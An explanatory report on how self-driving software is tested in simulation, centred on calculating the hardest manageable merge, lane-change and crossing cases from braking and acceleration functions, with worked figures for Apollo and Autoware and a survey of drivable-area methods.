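# Calculating the hardest manageable tests for self-driving systems, and measuring how hard a test is

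## How self-driving systems are tested in simulation

A self-driving system is software that drives a car, using data from cameras and other sensors to decide when to steer, accelerate and brake. Researchers also call it an autopilot or an ADS (autonomous driving system); this report uses "driving system" for all of these. Developers test driving systems on real roads, but they do most of the testing in simulated traffic because exhaustive road testing would cost too much and endanger people (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, 2026). The robotaxi company Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, which require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict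 credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

Most simulated miles, like most real ones, contain nothing difficult. Testers therefore build short encounters that force the car to respond, and they have to decide how hard to make them. If an encounter is so hard that no car could avoid crashing, testers learn little about the software from a crash. Researchers disagree about where that limit lies and how to measure difficulty below it.

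### One test, from map to verdict

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open driving systems in a scenario where a car on a side road joins a main road at a yield sign. Traffic on the main road has right of way, and the speed limit there is 80 km/h.

A digital map contains the two roads, the point where they merge, the sign and the speed limit. The tester places three cars on the map. The ego vehicle, whose driving system is being tested, comes up the side road. An arriving vehicle approaches along the main road. A front vehicle stands on the main road beyond the merge, in the lane that the ego vehicle will enter. Every vehicle in a test other than the ego vehicle is called a surrounding vehicle. The critical zone is the stretch of road where the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle could collide.

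A test case consists of the ego vehicle's starting state and what the surrounding vehicles will do. In one test case for the merge, the ego vehicle is stopped at the yield sign, the arriving vehicle is 90 m from the merge point, and the front vehicle is 90 m beyond that point.

The simulator then plays the encounter forward in small steps. In CARLA, an open simulator that many research groups use, each step starts with simulated sensor data: the camera images, or the readings of a laser scanner (lidar), that the car would receive at that instant. From these the driving system computes its commands for a fixed slice of time. A model of the car's mechanics converts the commands into a new position and speed, the simulator updates the rest of the world, and the next step begins. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, describe this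 loop in detail. The full sequence of events that comes out is the scenario. (Elsewhere in the field, "scenario" often means the description that goes in.)

Finally, a program called the oracle judges the run. It checks the scenario state by state for collisions and broken traffic rules. It also records whether the ego vehicle stopped to let the arriving vehicle pass (caution) or went through first (progress). The verdicts in the 2024 tests include safe caution, safe progress, a collision in which the ego vehicle hits the arriving vehicle, a collision in which the arriving vehicle hits the ego vehicle, a software failure, and a blockage, where the ego vehicle gets stuck halfway and obstructs the road. After a collision, the oracle assigns fault to whichever car struck the other with its front end. This rule is easy to program but rather crude, because a car that pulls out a few metres ahead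 of fast traffic is not held at fault if the car behind runs into it.

Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, failed the test case above. The ego vehicle waited at the sign, pulled out just as the arriving vehicle reached the merge point, and drove into its side. When Li and colleagues moved the arriving vehicle back to 100 m, Apollo merged safely.

### Tests nobody could pass, and tests anybody could

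A safe policy is a way of driving through a test case without a collision or a broken traffic rule. Apollo had two in the 90 m case: it could have stayed at the sign until the main road was clear, or gone at once. Li and colleagues calculated from the car's braking and acceleration that it could safely leave the sign whenever the arriving vehicle was at least 59.5 m away, assuming that the arriving vehicle brakes once it finds a car in its lane. The crash counts against Apollo because a safe policy existed.

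Other test cases have no safe policy. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 20 m before the merge point at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the front vehicle is stopped in its path just past that point. Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop from that speed, so it will hit the front vehicle, as would a perfect driver with the same brakes. Failing a driving system for a case it could not have handled is a false rejection.

What a car can handle also depends on the assumptions made about other road users. Nominal conditions are those the car is designed for: its brakes, tyres and steering work, signs and markings are clear, and other road users obey the rules. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car on a priority road that collides with a car whose driver has run a stop sign. They would not blame the driving system for that crash. Real drivers do run stop signs,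 though, and a tester may well want to know how the system copes. Li and colleagues put such cases in a separate category in their study of end-to-end systems, where a test case is "accidental" if it deliberately includes abnormal events, and "critical" if it pushes the car to its limits without making a crash inevitable.

The opposite error is harder to notice. In the merge, let the ego vehicle be *x*ₑ metres from the merge point at speed *v*ₑ, and the arriving vehicle *x*ₐ metres away at speed *v*ₐ. Neither changes speed. Let the critical zone extend *d* metres to each side of the merge point. The ego vehicle is then in the zone from time (*x*ₑ − *d*)/*v*ₑ to time (*x*ₑ + *d*)/*v*ₑ, and the arriving vehicle from (*x*ₐ − *d*)/*v*ₐ to (*x*ₐ + *d*)/*v*ₐ. They can collide only if the two intervals overlap, which requires

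|*x*ₑ/*v*ₑ − *x*ₐ/*v*ₐ| ≤ *d*/*v*ₑ + *d*/*v*ₐ.

At equal speeds, the cars collide only if |*x*ₑ − *x*ₐ| ≤ 2*d*, where *x*ₑ and *x*ₐ are the distances of the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle from the merge. With *d* = 5 m, they miss each other whenever those distances differ by more than 10 m, even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. If the ego vehicle starts 100 m from the merge and a tester picks the arriving vehicle's distance at random between 0 and 320 m, an ego vehicle that simply holds its speed would avoid a collision about 94 times in 100.

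A false acceptance occurs when a driving system passes a case that did not test it. To avoid this, Li and colleagues propose using only test cases in which the ego vehicle will fail unless it changes its speed. This rule excludes, for example, a green light that the car can reach and pass at its present speed, because a reckless driver and a careful one would do the same thing there. Even with this rule, an oracle that checks only for collisions will pass a car that stops at every empty junction and holds up the traffic behind it.

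### Who drives the other cars

The outcome of the merge depends on the arriving vehicle as well, and testers have three ways of moving it.

The simplest way to control another vehicle in simulation is a script, a fixed path with fixed timings that the vehicle follows whatever the ego vehicle does. Replayed recordings of traffic don't react to the ego vehicle either, so Waymo considers replay insufficient. This limitation matters less at a yield sign, where the arriving vehicle has right of way and need not adapt to a car on the side road. Li and colleagues accept scripts only for cases of this kind. A scripted vehicle that should give way may cause the crash itself.

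A reacting vehicle follows a rule that takes the ego vehicle's position and speed into account. The rule may make it brake when a car pulls out, as most drivers would, or drive into the ego vehicle's path to provoke a failure. Scripted and reacting vehicles are both often called "non-player characters" (NPCs), a term from video games. Li and colleagues doubt that testers can get much from reacting vehicles, because they think a rule that keeps a test hard and still leaves the ego vehicle a way out is as difficult to design as a safe driving system.

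The third option is to give each surrounding vehicle a full driving system. This produces plausible traffic but makes results harder to interpret. In some of the 2024 Apollo runs, the ego vehicle approached the merge at 5 or 10 m/s. The arriving vehicle slowed down once it detected the ego vehicle, which could then merge without accelerating hard. Those passes depended on both vehicles' driving systems, and the test was easier than the starting distances alone would suggest.

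### Modular and end-to-end driving systems

How a driving system is built affects how it can be tested. A modular system divides the job among separate components. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. At the yield sign, sensing collects the camera and lidar data, perception identifies a car on the main road, prediction estimates when it will reach the merge, planning chooses whether to wait or go, and control works the pedals. An error in one component can affect those after it. If perception misses the arriving vehicle, planning can work correctly and still send the car into a collision. However, engineers can inspect each component's output to find where the error began.

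An end-to-end system, in the strict sense, is a single learned network that turns sensor data into control commands. Of the four end-to-end systems that Li and colleagues tested, only MILE fits that description. The other three use a network to plan a path and a conventional controller to convert it into commands. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the term overloaded, since many systems called end-to-end keep recognisable internal stages and train them together towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo has moved partway towards end-to-end design by replacing many small components with a few large models. It has also added an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, because it regards a pure end-to-end network as too opaque to trust. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026),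 end-to-end learning is displacing modular designs as the main engineering and commercial strategy.

Modular and end-to-end systems are tested differently. In the 2024 tests, the simulator gave the modular systems the state of the surroundings directly, so their tests left out perception errors. End-to-end systems need simulated images. Apollo and two of the other modular systems have explicit formulas for how hard the car brakes and accelerates, and a tester can use them to calculate its stopping distance. End-to-end systems have no such formulas, so Li and colleagues had to measure stopping distances by starting each car farther and farther from an obstacle until it stopped in time.

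In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners at a long-established carmaker, who drew up twelve open questions about testing. Five practitioners then rated the questions on a five-point scale. The two highest-rated questions, which both scored 4.40, were how the choice between modular and end-to-end design should change testing, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete.

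### Why testers must choose

Another question on that list was how to handle an infinite space of test cases. Even the merge has one, because positions and speeds are continuous. Rounding them off does not help much. The simplest version of the merge has four variables: the ego vehicle's distance and speed, and the distances of the arriving and front vehicles. A hundred values for each make 100 million test cases. At twenty seconds per case, a simulator running in real time would need more than sixty years to run them all. Adding rain, a cyclist or a second lane would create even more cases.

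A coarser grid takes less time but can miss the failure. Li and colleagues began with steps of 40 m and then tested more finely wherever the verdict switched from caution to progress. Apollo's crash at 90 m falls between the 80 m and 120 m runs, neither of which produced a crash. The arithmetic of the blind merge suggests that random traffic is no better at finding such moments, because most arrangements of cars contain no conflict. Testers look for hard cases instead. Of the 17 studies that Song and colleagues selected as relevant to the carmaker's two top questions, 16 propose ways of generating such cases.

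Four schools of simulation testing choose their test cases differently. One calculates, from the car's braking and acceleration, the smallest gaps at which it can still go through safely, and places tests around them to find failures the car could have avoided. Search-based testing reruns the merge many times, shifting distances and speeds towards whatever brought the cars closest to crashing, to find crashes and broken traffic rules. Coverage-guided fuzzing, named after a method of testing ordinary software with randomly altered inputs, changes test cases at random and keeps those that made the ego vehicle behave in a new way, to find behaviour that earlier runs did not bring out. Combinatorial testing starts from a list of features, such as the type of junction, the weather and the kind of vehicle arriving, and builds a compact set of test cases in which every pair of features occurs together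 at least once, to find failures that only a particular combination triggers.

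## Calculating the hardest manageable case from braking and acceleration

The 59.5 m that Apollo needs at the yield sign comes from critical configuration testing (CCTest), a method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 and wrote about again in two papers, in January and July 2025. Testers use it to calculate the smallest gaps in traffic that the car can use safely at a given junction. They then run cases with gaps smaller and larger than these, between which the driving system has to change from waiting to going. They need a map, a speed limit and figures for the car's braking and acceleration, but no recorded traffic or automated search.

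### Three vehicles and four numbers

A busy junction may hold dozens of vehicles, but Li and colleagues keep only three: the ego vehicle, the nearest vehicle ahead on its route, and the next vehicle due to arrive on a road that meets its route. A driver can act only on what is in view, and right-of-way rules make each driver responsible for a limited stretch of road. The ego vehicle therefore has to deal with these two vehicles before any others, and the rest of the traffic should make no difference. In practice it can. LMDrive, one of the end-to-end systems, merged ahead of an arriving car in one run but waited when Li and colleagues added another car behind the arriving one.

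Where a bend or a building blocks the view, the tester assumes that a vehicle is arriving at the speed limit from the point where the view of the other road ends, and that an obstacle occupies the ego vehicle's lane where the view ahead ends. The tester can then treat an empty road with a blind bend like an occupied one.

Li and colleagues treat a long journey as a chain of such encounters. They rely on an earlier proof, for driving systems designed to be safe from the outset, that a car which drives safely through each encounter in turn drives safely along the whole route. They test four kinds of encounter: merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. Overtaking amounts to two lane changes. They leave out simply driving along a road, because the other manoeuvres already include most of what it involves.

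Each of the three vehicles has a distance and a speed, which makes six numbers. The worst-case argument below fixes the speeds of the arriving and front vehicles, so four numbers remain:

- *x*ₑ, the ego vehicle's distance from the critical zone
- *v*ₑ, the ego vehicle's speed
- *x*ₐ, the arriving vehicle's distance from the critical zone
- *x_f*, the distance from the far end of the zone to the front vehicle

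In a merge, the critical zone is the point where the lanes join. In a crossing, it extends along the ego vehicle's route, for 24 m in the 2024 tests.

The ego vehicle can either stop before the zone and wait (caution), or accelerate through the zone and then brake behind the front vehicle (progress). The critical values are the smallest *x*ₐ and *x_f* at which progress is calculated to be safe.

### The braking and acceleration functions

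Three functions describe the car's braking and acceleration, in place of a full mechanical model. The braking function B(*v*) is the distance the car needs to stop from speed *v*. AT(*v*, *x*) is the time it takes to cover a distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*, and AV(*v*, *x*) is its speed at the end of that distance. Li and colleagues require that a car at rest needs no distance to stop, that a faster car never stops in less distance than a slower one, and that a longer distance never takes less time to cover.

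If the driving system's code contains explicit limits, a tester can calculate all three functions. Apollo's code caps acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s². It also limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to between −4 and 2 m/s³. Apollo's braking therefore increases at a constant rate, holds at the maximum if there is time to reach it, and decreases at a constant rate as the car comes to rest. The tester integrates the braking rate over time to get the speed, solves for the time when the speed reaches zero, and integrates the speed up to that time to get the braking distance.

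From 5 m/s (18 km/h), Apollo's braking builds up for 0.9 seconds to about 3.7 m/s² and then eases off over 1.8 seconds, stopping the car in 6.1 m. The same calculation gives stopping distances of 17.3 m from 10 m/s, 31.7 m from 15 m/s and 50.0 m from 20 m/s. From 80 km/h, the speed limit on the main road, it gives 59.5 m. A car that immediately braked at 6 m/s² would need 41 m, so the gradual build-up and release account for nearly a third of Apollo's stopping distance at that speed.

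The calculation for acceleration is the same, except that the tester solves for the time the car takes to cover the distance *x*. Starting at 5 m/s, Apollo covers 10 m in 1.7 seconds and reaches 6.9 m/s. From the same starting speed, it covers 30 m in 3.8 seconds and reaches 11.1 m/s.

Where the code has no such limits, testers measure the functions in simulation. They measure B(*v*) with the obstacle test already described. For acceleration, Li and colleagues started each end-to-end system at speed *v* on a clear road, let it drive a distance *x*, and recorded the time and the final speed. In 2024, they had measured the acceleration of the driving system built into CARLA by setting a speed limit above the car's starting speed, noting how far the car travelled before reaching it, and raising the limit until that distance equalled *x*.

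Measured functions can look strange. The end-to-end system MILE stopped in 2.4 m from both 4 m/s and 5 m/s. CARLA's built-in system stopped from 5 m/s in 0.8 m, which takes an average braking rate of 15.6 m/s², more than 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity. Li and colleagues call its functions unrealistic, and ordinary tyres could not brake that hard. A measured stopping distance also includes any delay before the system reacts to the obstacle, so late detection makes B(*v*) longer.

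Small errors in the functions matter. At 80 km/h, an error of a tenth of a second in AT moves the arriving vehicle's critical distance by 2.2 m. This is one reason testers run a range of cases around the calculated values, not just the hardest one.

### Why a fast arriving vehicle and a stopped front vehicle are the worst case

Li and colleagues argued in July 2025 that every policy that is safe in one test case is also safe in an easier case where the ego vehicle starts from the same place at the same speed. Here, a case is easier if, at every moment, the arriving vehicle is at least as far away and no faster, and the front vehicle is at least as far ahead and no slower.

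A tester can therefore make a case harder by raising the arriving vehicle's speed to the legal limit and slowing the front vehicle to a standstill. If the ego vehicle can go through safely with the arriving vehicle at 80 km/h and the front vehicle stopped, it can also do so when the arriving vehicle is driving at 60 km/h or the front vehicle is pulling away. The tester knows without running these milder versions that a safe policy exists for them, but not whether the driving system will find it.

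The argument is too broad. For example, an ego vehicle that is 6.1 m from the merge and holds a steady 5 m/s arrives after 1.2 seconds. If an arriving vehicle starts 10 m away at 80 km/h, it passes the merge in less than half a second, and the ego vehicle merges behind it. If the arriving vehicle instead starts 27 m away at the same speed, the same policy makes the two cars meet at the merge point, even though the greater distance should make the case easier.

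The argument holds for the two options that the method considers. If the ego vehicle goes first, extra distance to the arriving vehicle can only help. If it stops and waits until the road is clear, the arriving vehicle's distance does not matter. The conclusion about the worst case holds only because the method leaves out a manoeuvre that human drivers routinely use.

The calculation also assumes nominal conditions. If the arriving driver does 100 km/h on the 80 km/h road, the gap Apollo needs at the yield sign grows from 59.5 m to about 87 m.

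### Merging onto a main road

In a merge or a crossing, caution is possible if the ego vehicle can stop before the critical zone:

B(*v*ₑ) ≤ *x*ₑ.

The merging and crossing tests start the ego vehicle at that distance, *x*ₑ = B(*v*ₑ), the last point where it can still either stop or go.

For progress in a merge, the ego vehicle needs a time AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ) to reach the merge point. Meanwhile the arriving vehicle, travelling at the speed limit *v*ₗ, covers *v*ₗ · AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ). It then finds a car in its lane and needs room to stop. The 2024 condition adds the two distances:

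*x*ₐ ≥ *v*ₗ · AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ) + B(*v*ₗ).

The ego vehicle reaches the merge point at speed AV(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ) and must be able to stop behind the front vehicle:

*x_f* ≥ B(AV(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ)).

With Apollo driving at 5 m/s, the ego vehicle starts B(5) = 6.1 m from the merge point and takes about 1.1 seconds to get there. In that time, the arriving vehicle, at 22.2 m/s (80 km/h), covers about 24.6 m. Adding its stopping distance of 59.5 m gives a critical distance of 84.1 m. The ego vehicle reaches the merge point at about 5.8 m/s and needs 7.6 m to stop from that speed. The hardest merge that Apollo should manage from 5 m/s therefore has the arriving vehicle 84.1 m before the merge point and the front vehicle 7.6 m beyond it.

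"Safe" here means only that the merge causes no collision. The merge still forces a driver who has right of way to brake from 80 km/h to a halt, and many people would say the ego vehicle had failed to yield.

The formula is also crude when the ego vehicle starts from rest at the sign. The ego vehicle's distance from the merge point is then zero, so AT is also zero, and the 59.5 m is just the arriving vehicle's stopping distance. The result therefore doesn't depend on how quickly the ego vehicle can accelerate.

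### Two formulas for the same merge

The merge condition of July 2025 is different. Li and colleagues there require only that the ego vehicle reach the conflict point before the arriving vehicle does:

*x*ₐ ≥ *v*ₗ · AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ).

For Apollo from 5 m/s, this gives about 25 m instead of 84 m. The 59.5 m difference is the distance allowed for the arriving vehicle to brake.

In January 2025, Li and colleagues gave separate conditions for routes that merge and routes that cross. After a merge, the two cars share a lane, so the arriving vehicle must be able to brake behind the ego vehicle. After a crossing, their routes separate, so the ego vehicle only has to leave the zone before the arriving vehicle enters it. In July they used the shorter formula, the one for crossings, for both intersections and merges. They give no reason for dropping the braking distance.

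For a merge, the shorter formula fails. With the arriving vehicle 25 m away, both vehicles reach the merge point at the same moment, the ego vehicle at 5.8 m/s and the arriving vehicle at 22.2 m/s. The arriving vehicle would crash even if the ego vehicle never left its own road, because it needs 59.5 m to stop and the stopped front vehicle is only 32 m ahead of it. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases from the 2024 tests by removing every merge and lane change in which *x*ₐ and *x_f* together came to less than the arriving vehicle's stopping distance.

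Almost the whole 59.5 m of braking distance in the longer formula is necessary because the front vehicle is stopped. The ego vehicle has to stop behind it within 7.6 m, and the arriving vehicle has to stop behind them both. On a clear road, the arriving vehicle would only have to slow down to the ego vehicle's speed. With Apollo's braking, it would close about 36 m on the ego vehicle while doing so, and the critical distance would drop from 84 m to about 61 m.

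The longer formula does not strictly follow the worst-case assumption. An arriving vehicle that held 80 km/h throughout would hit any car that entered its lane at 5.8 m/s, unless that car could reach 80 km/h in time. Li and colleagues addressed this explicitly in 2024 by assuming that the arriving vehicle keeps its speed until the ego vehicle reaches the critical zone and may brake only then.

### Changing lanes

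A lane change is a merge in which the ego vehicle does not accelerate. In the 2024 tests it follows another vehicle on a two-lane road and moves into the next lane, covering 13.5 m on the way. It shows caution by staying in its lane, which is safe if it can stop behind the vehicle ahead. It can make progress if

*x*ₐ ≥ *v*ₗ · *x*ₑ/*v*ₑ + B(*v*ₗ) and *x_f* ≥ B(*v*ₑ).

At 5 m/s, the ego vehicle takes 2.7 seconds to cover the 13.5 m. A vehicle approaching from behind in the other lane covers 60 m in that time, and adding Apollo's stopping distance gives a critical value of about 120 m. At 20 m/s, the lane change takes 0.7 seconds and the critical value falls to 74.5 m, but the ego vehicle then needs 50 m of clear road ahead in the new lane.

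### Crossing at a yield sign

In a crossing, the ego vehicle has to cover its distance to the zone and the width of the zone itself, *w*, before the arriving vehicle gets there:

*x*ₐ ≥ *v*ₗ · AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ + *w*).

When it leaves the zone it must be able to stop behind the front vehicle:

*x_f* ≥ B(AV(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ + *w*)).

Apollo again starts 6.1 m back, now at 5 m/s, and has to cover about 30 m including the 24 m zone. This takes 3.8 seconds and brings it to 11.1 m/s. In that time, the arriving vehicle covers roughly 84 m at 80 km/h. Apollo needs about 20 m to stop from 11.1 m/s. The published critical values are 84.8 m and 20.2 m, respectively.

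The merge from the same speed has a critical distance of 84.1 m, almost the same as the crossing. Most of that distance is room for the arriving vehicle to brake, whereas in the crossing all of it is the distance that the arriving vehicle covers while the ego vehicle gets out of the way.

Li and colleagues calculated the following critical values for Apollo, in metres, with an 80 km/h limit on the arriving vehicle's road. Each pair lists the arriving vehicle's distance first, then the front vehicle's.

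| Ego vehicle's starting speed | Merge | Lane change | Crossing at a yield sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 59.5 / 0 | – | 120.0 / 15.4 |
| 5 m/s | 84.1 / 7.6 | 119.6 / 6.1 | 84.8 / 20.2 |
| 10 m/s | 95.1 / 21.8 | 89.6 / 17.3 | 73.9 / 32.2 |
| 15 m/s | 103.3 / 40.1 | 79.5 / 31.7 | 71.5 / 49.8 |
| 20 m/s | – | 74.5 / 50.0 | – |

A higher starting speed increases the gap needed in the merge, because the ego vehicle starts one stopping distance away and that distance grows quickly with speed. In the crossing, it reduces the gap needed, because the ego vehicle spends most of the time clearing the 24 m zone.

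There are other hardest cases besides these pairs, which assume that the car accelerates as hard as it can. A car that accelerates less needs a larger gap to the arriving vehicle but less room in front. In the crossing from 5 m/s, a car that held its speed would take 6 seconds to clear the zone. The arriving vehicle would have to be at least 134 m away, but the front vehicle could be as close as 6.1 m. A case with the front vehicle 10 m beyond the junction and the arriving vehicle 140 m away is therefore manageable, although 10 m is about half the critical value of 20.2 m.

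Li and colleagues allowed for such cases in 2024. In July 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that safe progress is possible only if both distances reach their critical values. That claim is too strong, and a tester who took it literally would excuse a driving system for waiting in some cases where it could have gone safely.

A test becomes too easy once the ego vehicle can ignore the arriving vehicle, hold its speed and stay safe. In the merge from 5 m/s, this happens at a gap of about 87 m. At smaller gaps the ego vehicle has to respond, but accelerating makes the difference between a safe merge and an unsafe one only between 84 m and 87 m. In the crossing, that range is 85 m to 134 m. A merge is therefore a poor test of whether a driving system uses its acceleration well, and a crossing is a much better one.

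### Crossing at traffic lights

At traffic lights, the calculation uses the timing of the lights instead of an arriving vehicle. The worst moment for the light to change is just after the ego vehicle has decided to go, so the test begins as green turns to yellow. In the 2024 tests, the light is yellow for 3 seconds, then all the lights are red for 2 seconds before the side road gets a green light.

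The ego vehicle must enter the zone before yellow ends and leave it before the side road's light turns green:

AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ) ≤ 3 s and AT(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ + *w*) ≤ 5 s.

The condition on the front vehicle is the same as at the yield sign.

From 5 m/s, Apollo reaches the zone after 1.1 seconds and leaves it after 3.8, so it can go as long as the front vehicle is at least 20.2 m beyond the junction. From a standstill at the line, it needs about 5.4 seconds to cover 24 m. By then the side road has had a green light for 0.4 seconds, so Apollo has to wait wherever the front vehicle is.

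### Starting speeds between the tested ones

The tests use only a few starting speeds, 5 m/s apart. Li and colleagues showed in July 2025 how to calculate cases that are manageable at every speed in between. For a given distance between the ego vehicle and the zone, the calculation needs only the lowest and highest speeds in the range. The ego vehicle takes longest to arrive at the lowest speed, so the critical distance for the arriving vehicle at that speed is enough for all the others. It needs the most room to stop at the highest speed, so the critical distance for the front vehicle at that speed is enough for all the others.

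For example, suppose Apollo is 20 m from the merge point, travelling at between 5 and 10 m/s. Starting at 5 m/s, it needs 2.9 seconds to reach the merge point, so the arriving vehicle must be 124 m away, including braking room. Starting at 10 m/s, it reaches the merge point at 12.1 m/s and needs about 23 m to stop. With the arriving vehicle at 124 m and the front vehicle at 23 m, Apollo has a safe way through at every speed in the range. However, these cases are easier than the hardest manageable case for any particular speed. To get closer to the hardest case, a tester has to divide the range into smaller intervals.

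### Whose limits the tests reflect

One objection to this method is that a cautious driving system gets easier tests, because the functions reflect limits that its programmers chose. Apollo needs 5.4 seconds to cross the 24 m at the traffic lights because its code caps acceleration at 2 m/s², and many ordinary cars could cross faster.

Autoware, another open driving system, caps acceleration at 1 m/s² in its code, so it needs 7.4 seconds to clear the yield-sign crossing from a standstill. Its critical distance for the arriving vehicle is 165 m, compared with 120 m for Apollo. A car that pulled away at a steady 3 m/s² would clear the zone in 4 seconds and need a gap of 89 m. A developer could therefore make the hardest calculated crossing easier by lowering the cap in the code, without improving the driving.

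Li and colleagues introduce the functions as describing the vehicle, an electromechanical system that responds to commands from its software. If so, two driving systems installed in the same car should share one set of functions. But the published functions for Apollo and Autoware come from the software.

The effect of the acceleration cap depends on the manoeuvre. In a lane change, the cap does not affect the critical values because the ego vehicle holds its speed. In a merge, it has little effect because the arriving vehicle's stopping distance makes up most of the total. Autoware's critical gap in the merge from 5 m/s is slightly smaller than Apollo's, at 80.7 m against 84.1 m, because Autoware stops in a shorter distance from that speed and so starts closer to the merge. The objection is strongest for the two kinds of crossing.

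A system with a gentler critical value is still at fault if it crashes, because every test starts the ego vehicle at a distance from which it can stop, so it can always wait safely. If Autoware pulls out in front of a vehicle 100 m away and they collide, Autoware has failed, even though by its own figures it could not have crossed in time. The modular systems also faced arriving vehicles at distances from 0 to 320 m, not only those near the calculated value.

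The critical value does change whether waiting counts as overcautious. If Autoware stays at the sign when the arriving vehicle is 140 m away, its own figures justify the decision, but by Apollo's figures it is holding up traffic for no reason. An overcautious system can therefore go undetected, which is a real gap in a method meant to detect overcaution as well as crashes.

The braking function matters more for safety, because it determines where each test begins. Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop from 15 m/s. A driver who stamped on the pedal would stop in about 21 m if the brakes reached the same 6 m/s² within a quarter of a second. If a stopped vehicle appears 25 m ahead, the car could stop in time, but not with Apollo's programmed braking. CCTest rules out that case as unmanageable, so it cannot reveal that the software brakes too gently for an emergency. It also rules out cases that a network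 would fail by reacting late, because the delay is part of the network's measured stopping distance. Calculating the functions from the car's physical limits, and using them for every driving system installed in it, would bring such cases back into the tests.

Li and colleagues warn that unrealistic functions can mislead in either direction. CARLA's built-in system, with its impossible brakes, has a critical distance of only 31.5 m for the merge from a standstill, about half of Apollo's. The problem with the end-to-end systems is their low speed. InterFuser never exceeds 5 m/s (18 km/h), and its critical distance for the same merge is 2.3 m, less than the length of a car. That figure fits an arriving vehicle that also travels at 5 m/s, so the test represents a main road where all traffic moves at that speed. Li and colleagues caution that such low top speeds can hide design flaws that would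 appear only in faster traffic.

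## Other calculated limits: free space, constraint solvers and reference drivers

CCTest considers only waiting and going, so it misses other options, such as steering around an obstacle. Some researchers instead calculate every position the car could still reach. Others use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that meet a list of conditions, to find a safe policy. Regulators and carmakers often set the limit at what a reference driver could handle.

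### Shrinking the drivable area

The drivable area at a given moment is the set of positions where the ego vehicle could be without having hit anything, and from which it could keep avoiding collisions until the end of the period under study. If the area is empty, no safe policy exists.

Söntges and Althoff, in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*, model the car as a point with a top speed and a maximum acceleration along and across the road. Every 0.15 seconds of simulated time, they expand the set of possible positions and speeds by everything the acceleration allows, then remove positions that are off the road or occupied by other vehicles. They cut what remains into rectangles, each with its own range of speeds, and start the next step from those. Finally, they discard rectangles that lead only to collisions. In their overtaking example, the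 area splits into a part behind the slower car and a part beyond it, so the calculation covers both braking and overtaking without anyone having to list those maneuvers in advance. Calculating three seconds ahead took 75 milliseconds.

A simple case shows how the area shrinks as speed rises. Suppose an obstacle blocks a single lane 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which can brake or accelerate at up to 10 m/s². The length of lane where the car could be after three seconds, short of the obstacle, stands in for the area. Starting at 20 m/s, the car stops after 20 m if it brakes fully and just reaches the obstacle if it holds its speed, so it could be anywhere along 40 m of lane. Starting at 30 m/s, it has 15 m left, and at 34 m/s only 3 m. At 35 m/s, even full braking brings it to the obstacle within three seconds, and nothing is left.

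Söntges and Althoff deliberately overestimate the area. They model the car as a point that can move sideways more freely than a real car, and they shrink its body to a circle of 0.9 m radius. If the area is empty, there was therefore no way out, but some remaining area does not guarantee an escape. In a highway example, some area remained after three seconds when the ego vehicle started at 35 m/s, but the area vanished at 43 m/s, so no evasive manoeuvre existed at that speed. To gauge the overestimate, they also grew a random tree of possible trajectories. The true area for their simplified car lies between the two results.

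The answer also depends on how the tester expects other vehicles to move. In another highway example, the ego vehicle could stay in its lane or move to either side if three surrounding vehicles kept their lanes and speeds. When Söntges and Althoff allowed for everything those vehicles might do, one could pull into the ego vehicle's lane and block it, so only the lane on the right remained open.

Althoff and Lutz, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, work backwards. They choose how much drivable area should remain and change the starting state of the vehicles until roughly that much does. No formula links the starting state to the area, so they nudge each starting position and speed slightly, recompute the area at every time step, and record the change per unit. Let **a**₀ be the list of areas in the original case, **a**ref the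 target list, *B* the table of recorded changes and Δ*x* the adjustments to the starting state. If the effects are proportional and add up, the new areas are **a**₀ + *B*Δ*x*, and the best adjustments minimise

(**a**₀ + *B*Δ*x* − **a**ref)ᵀ *W* (**a**₀ + *B*Δ*x* − **a**ref),

where *W* sets how much each time step counts. Minimising a squared error within linear limits, here mainly that every speed stays between zero and a maximum, is called quadratic programming, and computers solve such problems quickly.

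The effects are only roughly proportional, so a large adjustment can leave no area at all. When this happens, Althoff and Lutz use a binary search. They repeatedly move the value with the strongest effect on the area halfway back towards its previous setting until some area reappears. If this fails within a set number of attempts, they try the next value. Once there is area again, they return to quadratic programming.

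In the blocked lane, the target is 1 m of reachable lane after three seconds. The reachable lane is 40 m long at 20 m/s and 37.95 m at 21 m/s. Each extra metre per second seems to remove 2.05 m, which puts the target at about 39 m/s. A crash is certain at that speed, so the binary search goes back halfway towards 20 m/s, to 29.5 m/s, where 16.5 m remain. A new estimate from there gives 34.7 m/s, which leaves 0.95 m, close to the target.

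That case is in fact impossible. After three seconds of full braking, the car is still moving at 4.7 m/s and needs another 1.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle just after the calculation ends. A tester who uses this method has to continue the calculation until the danger has passed.

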